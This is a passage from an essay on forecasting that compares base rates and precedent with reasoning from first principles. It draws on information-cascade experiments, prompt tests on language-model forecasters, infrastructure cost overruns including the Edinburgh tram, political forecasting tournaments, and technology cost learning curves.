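Two misleading balls are therefore enough to send everyone the wrong way. The probability that the first two balls both point to the correct urn is 4/9, and the probability that both point to the wrong one is 1/9. If they differ, they cancel out and the process starts again, provided that people with evenly balanced evidence go by their own ball. In the long run, 80% of cascades are right. That is better than the 67% accuracy of a person relying on a single ball, but a hundred identical guesses can contain only two balls' worth of evidence. If a hundred people showed one another their balls instead, the majority colour would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

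For the same reason, a cascade should be easy to break. In the urn example, someone who has drawn three blue balls in a row should say "blue" even after a hundred people have said "red". *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, 2008) studied this by letting a second set of participants, who had better information, watch the first set's guesses.

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 with draws from urns, and paid participants for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses favoured one urn. This confirmed that cascades can happen among real people, but it didn't establish whether people follow others as often as they should.

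Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, used the results of 13 experiments of this kind to estimate which choice would have been best in each situation. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own information, they did so less than half the time. They should have switched as soon as their own information was more likely to be wrong than right, but the average participant switched only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. The third person in the urn example, whose evidence favours the red urn by exactly two to one, would be on the borderline.

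This reluctance substantially reduced participants' earnings. Someone who sticks to her own information when it has a 60% chance of being wrong will be right only 40% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that when following others was best, participants earned on average 53% of what they could have earned, hardly more than by choosing at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected that Weizsäcker's calculations used estimates of how likely each urn was and how reliable a single ball was, although the experimenters had told participants the actual figures. They argued that this could make rational behaviour look irrational. The size of the losses is therefore less certain than the 53% suggests. However, de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually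 beneficial and evolutionarily stable*, cite several other studies in which people gave too little weight to what others thought.

Stubbornness can still help the group. If the third person in the urn example said "blue" because she had drawn a blue ball, she would probably be wrong, but the fourth person would learn something new. de Courson and colleagues describe a model in which some people gather information and the rest follow the majority view of a random sample. When there are few followers, they are more accurate than the people who gather information, because they combine several opinions. But if there are too many, they mostly copy one another, as in Rogers's model, and the group can get stuck on a wrong answer.

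These studies test how people weigh others' choices against their own evidence, but that evidence is simpler than an argument from first principles. Participants know how reliable a ball is, and drawing one takes no effort. People who have spent months building an argument may be even less willing to give it up, and they usually can't calculate how reliable it is.

### Asking language models for base rates

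An experimenter can tell people to use base rates but can't easily check whether they do. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make it easy to compare many instructions on the same questions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about events such as elections, share prices and rocket launches. All the questions had answers by the end of December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

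The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The table shows how much some of the instructions changed the score compared with only asking for a probability.

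| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often the event happens in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical base rate, then adjust for this case | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Reason explicitly in Bayesian terms | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and choose one | +0.033 |

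Only the last two effects were statistically significant in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis found significant benefits from the first two instructions, but it treated all the forecasts as independent even though they came from four models answering the same 100 questions.

The result for Bayesian reasoning is surprising, since it is the standard way to combine a base rate with new evidence. The prompt told the models to start with a prior probability and update it using specific information. It produced the forecasts furthest from 50%, by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for the plain question. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it properly. Another possibility is that each update introduced a new number that could be wrong, as in the long chains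 of estimates that Yudkowsky criticised. The study can't show which explanation is correct.

The study is only weak evidence for preferring precedent to other reasoning. Asking for a base rate helped no more than asking for step-by-step reasoning, and a Bayesian forecaster may well start from a base rate. The more plausible lesson is that a rough adjustment to a base rate can be safer than a formal calculation with made-up inputs.

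A second study combined the more promising instructions and added two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. No prompt produced a significant improvement in the main analysis. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, wrote one prompt that raised the score by 0.023. They asked the models to think of related events and estimate how each would change the odds. Much more capable models have since replaced all of those in the study and may handle explicit calculation better.

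### Beyond tasks with fixed options

In each of these experiments, the researchers set the options and the scoring method beforehand. The wheel had 20,736 possible settings if each weight could sit in 12 positions, and only two factors affected its speed. A new lottery differed from earlier ones only in its prizes and probabilities. When a technology or policy is new in a more open-ended way, the most important factor may be one that nobody has thought to measure. None of the experiments tested whether people can find such a factor by reasoning, or how often they would imagine one that doesn't exist.

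Experimenters may also choose tasks that resemble one another without realising it. Liang describes a theory of how people play simple games, which had predicted existing laboratory results very well. She and the economist Drew Fudenberg trained an algorithm to look for games in which the theory would fail, and then had people play them. The theory predicted their play poorly, which showed that its earlier success had depended partly on which games experimenters tended to use.

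Understanding is most likely to matter when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works in order to adapt it to a new situation. This is plausible, but the wheel experiments in Lille and Gothenburg didn't test it, because the track never changed. On a much longer track, a good start might matter less and the best design might be different. A student who understood the wheel could then adjust the weights before the first attempt, while one who had only inherited a good design would have to experiment again.

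Even then, the students would get several quick attempts, whereas the managers of a new railway or power station usually get one and may wait a decade for the result.

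## Scored forecasts of projects and political events

Managing one railway project teaches planners little about how to forecast the next. A researcher with data on a few hundred transport projects can compare planners' forecasts with the outcomes. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, 2005) makes this comparison for projects on five continents. The table shows how far the outcomes differed from the forecasts planners had made when governments decided to build. The cost figures exclude inflation.

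| Forecast | Projects | Average difference | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of rail | 58 | +44.7% | 38.4 |
| Cost of bridges and tunnels | 33 | +33.8% | 62.4 |
| Cost of roads | 167 | +20.4% | 29.9 |
| Rail passengers | 25 | −51.4% | 28.1 |
| Road traffic | 183 | +9.5% | 44.3 |

Nine out of ten projects went over budget. A railway with the average rail errors in both cost and passenger numbers would cost about three times as much per passenger as its planners had forecast. Half of the road traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. When errors mostly go in one direction, as the cost errors do, planners can use past cases to correct them by shifting every forecast the other way. Shifting every forecast by the same amount doesn't correct errors that go in both directions.

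### Reference class forecasting

In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi turned the outside view into a procedure for the British Department for Transport. The planner first collects similar completed projects, ideally at least 20 or 30, and lists their cost overruns in order of size to see how common each level of overrun was. The planner then decides where the new project probably belongs in that list and adjusts its budget accordingly.

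In the British version, the adjustment is an "uplift", a percentage added to the estimated cost. The department's rail figures came from 46 projects. A planner who accepts a 50% risk of going over budget adds 40%, and one who accepts only a 20% risk adds 57%. The corresponding uplifts for roads are 15% and 32%. Flyvbjerg recommends the lower figure only for an investor with many projects, who can use savings on one to cover overruns on another. A city building a single tram line needs a larger uplift.

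A planner may have good reasons to think that the new project will do better than the others. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, suggest moving the planner's forecast toward the average for similar projects, and moving it further if the planner's past forecasts were less accurate. Suppose similar railways cost $7 billion on average, the planner expects this one to cost $4 billion, and the planner's past forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes. The adjusted forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = $5.2 billion. Few planners have forecast enough railways to calculate this correlation, so it is often a guess too.

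### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, for Line 2 of a planned tram network in Edinburgh. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Ove Arup, an engineering firm reviewing the plan for a Scottish Parliament committee, applied the rail uplifts instead. This gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance.

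Arup thought even these figures were probably too low. The uplifts measured how much costs had grown after the final decision to build, and Line 2 was still at a much earlier stage, when plans are vaguer and more can go wrong.

Nobody can check Arup's figures directly, because the city merged parts of its planned lines into a different route, from the airport to Newhaven, with a budget of £545 million. The line opened in 2014, about three years late, and ran only as far as York Place. The Herald gives the reported cost as £776.7 million, but a public inquiry found in 2023 that this left out some costs, including borrowing. The inquiry's best estimate was £835.7 million. The city spent another £207.3 million extending the line to Newhaven.

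The final business case for the route that the city tried to build, from December 2007, had a base cost of about £449 million. Adding 57% gives £705 million. Adding 80%, the uplift for 95% certainty, gives £808 million, still less than the inquiry's figure for the shorter line. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, since the uplifts exclude inflation and borrowing. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the overrun at 52% after inflation, just under the 57% uplift, although the city got a shorter line than it had planned. They also found that a larger set of rail projects, compiled in 2016, implied a higher uplift for 80% certainty than the 2004 data did.

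By 2007, however, the project team had stopped using the uplifts. In 2005 it had argued that a tram was a "standard" civil engineering project, a category with smaller overruns, but the study it relied on had data for only three such projects, all roads. The team then replaced the uplift with a simulation based on its own list of risks, and concluded that a 15% allowance gave 90% certainty. Judging by past rail projects, that certainty required an uplift of 68%. The team also said its allowance was larger than the official guidance required, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated from the project's own figures that the allowance was £51.6 million and the guidance implied £72.6 million.

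The team did compare the tram with seven other light-rail projects in Britain and Ireland, none of which had gone more than 25% over budget. Seven cases are too few to show much about rare, large overruns, but they probably looked more relevant than 46 assorted railways. Choosing between a few similar projects and a larger, more varied group is an example of the reference class problem, and here several hundred million pounds were at stake.

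Flyvbjerg helped to devise the uplifts, so he had an interest in blaming the team for dropping them. According to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, the inquiry put a significant part of the blame on mismanagement by the city's project company. That doesn't count against the method, because some earlier railways were presumably mismanaged too, and their overruns are in the data. Few teams would include their own mismanagement in a list of risks, even a list as long as the Edinburgh team's, which had 237 by 2005.

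For the later extension to Newhaven, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects made a new forecast from past light-rail projects. It recommended adding 17% to the cost estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. British Trams Online's *Edinburgh Trams Inquiry report finally released* reports that the extension had no big overruns or major delays, but one success isn't enough to show whether the forecast helped.

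### Whether budgets became more accurate

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared many more projects. A study for the British Treasury had found an average cost overrun of 38% in 50 large public projects from before the government required reference class forecasting. Park, who had no part in developing the method, found an average of 5% in 39 government transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019.

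Some of this improvement probably comes from a change in the kind of project. The earlier group covered public procurement in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. A fairer starting point is Flyvbjerg's average overrun of 20.4% for roads. If planners had kept underestimating costs by as much as before, but someone had added 15% to every road budget, the average overrun would have fallen to 4.7% (1.204 / 1.15 − 1), close to the 4.66% average for Park's British roads.

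The close match is partly luck, but it suggests that larger budgets could account for the whole improvement. The individual forecasts were still poor. Park's 39 projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. The method seems to have helped the government predict the total cost of its projects, but not which ones would miss their budgets.

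Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners relied on simulations of risk. American budgets are supposed to be high enough for 70% of projects to stay within them, but only 53% did. The British target was 50%, and 62% of the 39 British projects stayed within budget. The American shortfall is too large to put down to chance, but the British surplus could be chance, since 39 projects with a true success rate of 50% would do at least this well about one time in ten. After adjusting the British budgets to the American standard, Park found that average overruns were about 12 percentage points lower in Britain. For roads alone, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Park's data leave out cancelled projects and any cost increases during planning.

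*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), the most recent review, covers 61 articles. Most of the comparisons favour the method. For 420 Turkish public buildings, for example, it would have forecast costs more accurately than the usual approach. But most such studies apply the method to past projects, whose promoters no longer have a reason to resist or manipulate it. Themsen followed a Danish project costing billions of kroner while it was under way and found no improvement in the estimates. Fridgeirsson saw no clear reason to adopt the method for Icelandic transport projects, where the existing forecasts were already fairly good.

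Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan asked what would have happened if the World Bank had used the method to decide which of 57 hydropower projects to finance. It would have rejected some bad dams, but also some whose benefits exceeded their costs, and the portfolio would have been no better. In the break-even rule, losing those worthwhile dams is the harm from overturning a good decision. The rule therefore applies when precedent overturns a detailed plan, as it does here, as well as when reasoning from first principles overturns precedent.

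### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

People are often too optimistic without meaning to mislead anyone. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, although they had nothing to gain by being wrong. Forecasters like these should welcome a base rate and can apply it themselves.

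Other forecasters know that their cost estimates are too low. "You will often as a planner know the real costs", one British planner said in an interview, before explaining that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. In the 1950s, the premier of New South Wales, Joe Cahill, announced a budget of 7 million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House, which ended up costing 102 million. He had construction start before the drawings were complete so that no successor could stop it.

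In a study of 234 rail and road projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to how governments fund the projects. Cities compete for rail grants, so each has a reason to make its project look good, while road agencies usually receive a fixed sum to divide among projects. Planners also have more experience with roads.

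A base rate works less well against deliberate understatement, because the promoter can submit a lower estimate to offset the uplift. If Edinburgh's promoter had wanted to keep the total for Line 2 at £320 million after a 57% uplift, it could have submitted a base cost of £204 million instead of £255 million. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this. Also, if past overruns are partly the result of lies, an uplift based on them will give an honest planner too much money, and contractors tend to use up the excess.

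Someone other than the promoter therefore has to choose the reference class and check the base cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also want promoters to bear part of any overrun, and suggest that private investors put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. Kahneman told Park that the outside view should reduce both kinds of error if independent agencies do the checking. Flyvbjerg was more doubtful about cases where deception is the main problem. Park thinks the British results support Kahneman, but they are a poor test because the sample is mostly roads, and deliberate slanting seems to be rare in road projects.

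### Several comparisons instead of one

Most people who reason from precedent have no database, so they think of one similar case, often a memorable success. In *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012), Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer asked private-equity investors to forecast the return on a current deal, and then to recall comparable deals and their returns. The typical forecast was almost 50% higher than the return on the comparable deals, and many investors lowered their forecasts after seeing the gap. Considering several comparisons can therefore reduce optimism, but the current deals were still in progress, so the study could not establish whether the new forecasts were more accurate.

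A second test, on film revenues, did have known outcomes. It used a method that gives more weight to the past cases most similar to the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues report that this method beat regression models, which fit a formula to past data.

Researchers can also test which comparisons work when records are plentiful, as they are for company sales but not for tram projects. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, tested different ways of choosing similar companies, using data on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. Past sales growth and past changes in profit margins were especially useful for forecasting a firm's sales. Condensing a larger set of financial measures into a few combined ones improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead sales were forecast.

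Conflicts offer far fewer cases, and no two are very similar. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a procedure for forecasting them in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). Experts read disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a labour dispute or a hostile takeover. They listed similar conflicts they knew of, rated how similar each was, and noted which of the possible outcomes its result matched. The researchers then derived the forecast mechanically from these answers, so that the experts could not override it.

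These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, but this group was smaller and may have known more to begin with. Each method was tested on about a hundred forecasts, but these covered only eight conflicts, so a few unusual conflicts could have changed the result considerably.

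Green had also given the same conflicts to game theorists, who are trained to predict what people will do from their incentives. They were right about a third of the time, no better than the unaided experts. But when students acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, their decisions matched the real ones about 60% of the time. This was at least as accurate as forecasting from analogies, and the students didn't use any past cases. Reasoning from incentives may fail in conflicts because each side keeps reacting to the other, and those reactions are easier to act out than to follow in one's head.

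### Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, he distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, perhaps because the more they knew, the more easily they could fit events to their theory.

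Even the foxes did worse than simple statistical rules. The best human forecasters accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 25% to 30% for rules that extended recent trends and 47% for more elaborate statistical models. This is good evidence against relying on a single theory in politics, but weaker evidence against causal reasoning in general, since the foxes also used theories. They used more of them and were less confident in them.

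Tetlock later helped to run a team in a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of less than an hour, which taught them to look for comparison classes, update their forecasts, average several estimates and avoid common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the course improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each year of the tournament.

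A 10% better score is a good result for an hour-long course, but it reflects a small change in any one forecast. For someone who gave a 70% chance to an event that then happened, it is equivalent to having said 71.5%. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes, because everyone who took the course also learned the other techniques. Forecasts were more accurate when people said they had used a comparison class, but people are more likely to find one for an easy question.

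### What the scoring rewards

Tournament organisers need questions that will have a clear answer soon, usually within months. Most governments and borders don't change in that time, so a forecaster who knows how often they do has a large advantage. Most road projects use familiar methods and can be compared with hundreds of finished roads. The selection of cases in both records therefore favours precedent, and it includes few of the cases where first-principles reasoning would help most.

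Past overruns can help forecast the cost of something new, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested. Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied 44 chemical process plants, many of them the first to use a new technology, and found that they typically cost more than twice the initial estimate. But a company planning another such plant can't use that figure to predict whether its process will work.

Average scores can also hide the value of noticing rare changes. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 questions end in a sharp break with the past. One forecaster gives a 5% chance of a break on every question and gets a Brier score of 0.048 (lower is better). Another studies the causes and gives a 90% chance to all 50 breaks, but also to 95 that never happen, and 5% to the rest. Her score of 0.080 would put her well behind in a tournament. But people would be better off acting on her warnings if a missed break does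 more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm.

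## Scored forecasts of technology costs

Price records for some technologies go back decades, so researchers can score much longer forecasts than tournaments allow. They mostly test two rules for extending a trend. Under Wright's law, a technology's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

*C* = *C*₁ / *X*ʷ

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *X* is the number made so far, and *w* sets how fast the cost falls. The law is named after Wright, who published a study of aircraft production in 1936. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) recounts his finding that the labour needed to build one more aircraft fell by 20% each time the total number built doubled. At that rate, *w* is about 0.32, and three doublings cut the cost to about 51% of the original (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

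Moore's law was originally about the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled roughly every two years. In the generalised version, the cost of any technology changes at a constant rate over time:

*C*ₜ = *C*₀ × e^(*μt*)

*C*₀ is the cost today, *t* is the number of years ahead, and *μ* is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. A *μ* of −0.1 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

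A forecaster can use either rule without knowing what the technology does.

### Forecasting from the past

Researchers test such rules by hindcasting: they fit the rule only to data from before some past date, then compare its forecasts with what happened next. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts, each using six years of prices to forecast up to 20 years ahead.

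They expected the average squared error to grow in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*² / *m*,

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly price changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from misjudging the trend itself, and it grows faster because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off course every year. With *m* = 5, the sum is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year one, so the typical error is about 3.2 times as large. These are errors in the logarithm of the cost. If five-year forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.3, 20-year forecasts are wrong by a factor of about 2.3.

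The errors did grow in roughly this way. They were larger than the simplest version of the model implied, because unusually good or bad years tended to come in runs, but with a single adjustment for this, the model matched the results at nearly every horizon. Using more years of data also improved the forecasts, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. Some technologies had structural breaks, but these weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts overall. A break can also speed up progress, as seems to have happened with space launches around 2010, according to *From Sputnik to Starship*.

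Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. This is an important weakness in the test, because someone forecasting at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. The results are therefore better evidence of how predictable progress is in technologies that do improve than of whether a new technology will improve.

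### Time or production

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's on 51 of the same technologies. Wright's law seems to have the stronger rationale, since people learn by making things and not by waiting. Its forecasts also used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

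The reason is mostly arithmetic. If cumulative production grows by 26% a year, it doubles every three years. A 20% fall in cost with each doubling then equals a 7.2% fall per year, and the two rules give identical forecasts. Cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production, so in most of these industries it grew at a nearly constant rate.

The choice matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology. If production causes costs to fall, buying more solar panels now will make them cheaper sooner, but if costs fall with time regardless, the government could wait. It is hard to tell from past data which is true, because lower prices also lead people to buy more, and research can reduce costs while production is growing. A forecaster who credits all of the fall to production will expect too much from a subsidy, which is the problem Lucas identified in economic models.

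A study of production during the Second World War offers better evidence, because military demand raised output for reasons that had little to do with price. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that the study found higher demand lowered costs, though time and production again predicted costs about equally well.

The rate of learning also varies between technologies. In Lafond and colleagues' data, each doubling of cumulative production reduced costs by about 44% for transistors, 23% for solar panels and 5% for wind turbines. They think the traditional figure of 20% partly reflects which technologies people chose to study first.

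### Trends against experts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) scored forecasts from expert elicitations and four trend models against actual costs in 2019. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a range of likely future costs, usually with a middle estimate. The forecasts started from various past years. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies studied: nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water.

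The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both approaches were too pessimistic, with middle forecasts higher than the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so costs fell faster than the past record implied.

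The experts may not have been reasoning from first principles, so this result doesn't show that the method failed. They gave numbers, and nobody scored the reasoning behind them. They could have extended a trend, thought through the engineering, repeated a colleague's figure, or combined these. They may also have had reasons to be cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in 2021 that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that much in a decade.

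A fairer test would use bottom-up estimates, which add up the costs of a mature design's parts, much as Musk did for battery materials. Meng and colleagues didn't score such estimates separately. Their comparison also covers at most ten years and a few related technologies, which all benefited from the same push for clean energy. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, one of the institutions involved, reports that the researchers warned against concluding that trend models are better in all or most cases.

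The experts' overconfidence is better established. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast energy costs for 2030. The experts expected lower costs if governments spent more on research, which is at least a causal judgement. But the amount of spending did not affect their confidence, although a large new research programme ought to make future costs harder to predict.

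One proposed remedy is a hybrid elicitation, which alternates between two groups. Technical specialists judge what the technology could do, and people who understand public policy and how new products spread judge what might help or hinder it. Its proposers ran a pilot study in which some forecasters first received briefings on policy, economic and social factors. These forecasters gave wider ranges than those who had no help, which is probably an improvement, given how often earlier ranges had missed the actual costs. But widening a range doesn't make the middle estimate more accurate, and in Meng and colleagues' study the middle estimates were wrong too.

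### How the forecasts have fared since

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) used prices up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, the average across countries in 2022 was 9.7 cents, within the range but well above the forecast. The comparison is rough because their average isn't specific to home systems and gives small, expensive markets as much weight as large, cheap ones.

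Baumgärtner and Farmer say that actual renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% ranges of such forecasts. Farmer helped develop the method, so he is assessing his own work, but the main alternative, integrated assessment models, did much worse. Governments and climate researchers rely on these models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that they projected solar costs to fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, when costs fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, the projected rate would reduce costs to 77% of their original level, while the actual rate would reduce them to 20%.

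The models have since improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their forecasts for 2040 with about 570 scenarios from 13 models. The wind figures agreed well. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had higher costs than their middle forecast, but most of the gap disappeared once they corrected the models' starting costs, which were often out of date. A modeller who gets the rate of change right can still be wrong for decades by starting from an old price. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) also criticizes many projections for solar and batteries as still too pessimistic.

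Expert forecasts of technology costs have been most wrong about batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together put the cost of battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends using Wright's law instead, with costs falling 28% each time cumulative production doubles, and forecasts a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour by 2050.

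That forecast also deserves some suspicion. The learning curve fits past prices almost perfectly, but a good fit to old data isn't a successful forecast. Going from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings, which would take only six years at the 60% annual growth in production that the paper reports. The figure for 2050 must therefore be based on much slower growth, and no one can tell from the past trend when that slowdown will happen.

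### Splitting a cost into parts

A trend in a total cost can hide parts that behave quite differently. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, took apart the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. It has three main components: building the plant, running it, and buying fuel. The fuel component is

(price of coal + transport) / (energy in the coal × efficiency of the plant).

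Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity from coal fell by 90%, to about 3 cents in 2006 prices. Better efficiency accounted for more than half of the drop. The first plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity, and by about 1960 the average plant converted about a third.

A forecaster in 1970 who extended the trend, a 90% fall in 68 years or 3.3% a year, would have predicted a cost of about 0.9 cents by 2006. The actual cost was nearly 5 cents. The forecaster could have seen in 1970 that something was wrong, because fuel alone already cost more than 0.9 cents. The price of coal had fluctuated for decades without any lasting trend, and efficiency had stopped improving. There was also a physical reason to doubt that efficiency would improve much again. The steam cycle in a typical modern plant can convert at most about 46% of the heat into work,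 and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave about 70% of that, or 32%. As Farmer and Lafond point out, even an extraordinary jump to 67% would only halve the fuel needed, while the cost of solar panels halves in about seven and a half years.

Breaking down the cost would have shown that the old trend couldn't last, but it would not have predicted the increase. Most of the increase came from construction costs, which doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls. Researchers still don't fully understand the rest.

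Baumgärtner and Farmer apply the same approach to wind and solar. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, and so has the rest of the cost of building a solar farm. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen in almost three decades. If that continues, wind power can never get much below $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap turbines become. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that in 2050 wind will cost $43 per megawatt-hour and solar $8. A trend line through the total cost of wind would miss the floor, because the falling cost of turbines has dominated the total so far.

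They also offer a plausible cause. Turbines got cheaper largely by getting bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install, whereas solar panels have stayed about the same size. But the floor is itself an extrapolation of a flat trend, and it would drop if builders found a standard way to put up large turbines.

If solar and wind kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. When it does, the forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law will diverge. Under plausible scenarios for slower growth, Wright's law puts solar at $12 to $15 in 2050 instead of $8. The past record gives little help in choosing between the two rules, because their forecasts have hardly ever differed.

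Assumed cost floors can be wrong, though. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (2023) gives modellers' use of floor costs as one reason they failed to foresee cheap solar power, and real prices repeatedly fell below such floors. There is much better evidence for a floor on the cost of coal power than a modeller's inability to see how solar panels could cost any less, because a coal plant has to burn coal, and more than a century of prices showed no sign of coal getting cheaper.

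Musk's figure of $80 per kilowatt-hour for battery materials is somewhere in between. The $27 forecast is about a third of that, so either the forecast is too low or the materials will have to change. They may well change, since batteries can use many different chemistries.

### Technologies with short records

Trend models are hard to apply to technologies whose costs barely show a trend. Suppose a company has built eight large power plants, and each doubling of the number built reduces the cost per plant by 10%. The eighth plant should then cost 27% less than the first. But if differences in site and design also make the plants' costs vary by 30%, that decline will be almost impossible to see. The next doubling will take another eight plants, perhaps over 20 years. A solar panel factory makes huge numbers of nearly identical units, so its managers can try an improvement and see the result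 quickly. They have more chances to learn, and forecasters get better data.

Nuclear power costs rose over the 20 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, and for several decades expert forecasts of the cost of American plants were too low by a factor of about three. Even a crude trend line would have been a useful warning. Meng and colleagues found a similar disagreement in forecasts for 2030. Trend models predicted lower costs than experts did for technologies made in small, repeatable units, and higher costs for the others.

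Before forecasters can apply Wright's law to electrolysers, they have to decide what counts as experience. Suppose the world has built seven gigawatts of an old type and one of a new type, and then builds seven more of the new type. If only the new type's own capacity counts, experience has doubled three times, and with a 20% cost reduction per doubling, the new type's cost falls to 51% of its earlier level. If the capacity of both types counts, experience has grown only from eight to 15 gigawatts, and the cost falls to about 82%. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that such choices can change real forecasts for electrolysers substantially, even with the same learning rate. Choosing between these assumptions requires some knowledge of what the two designs have in common.

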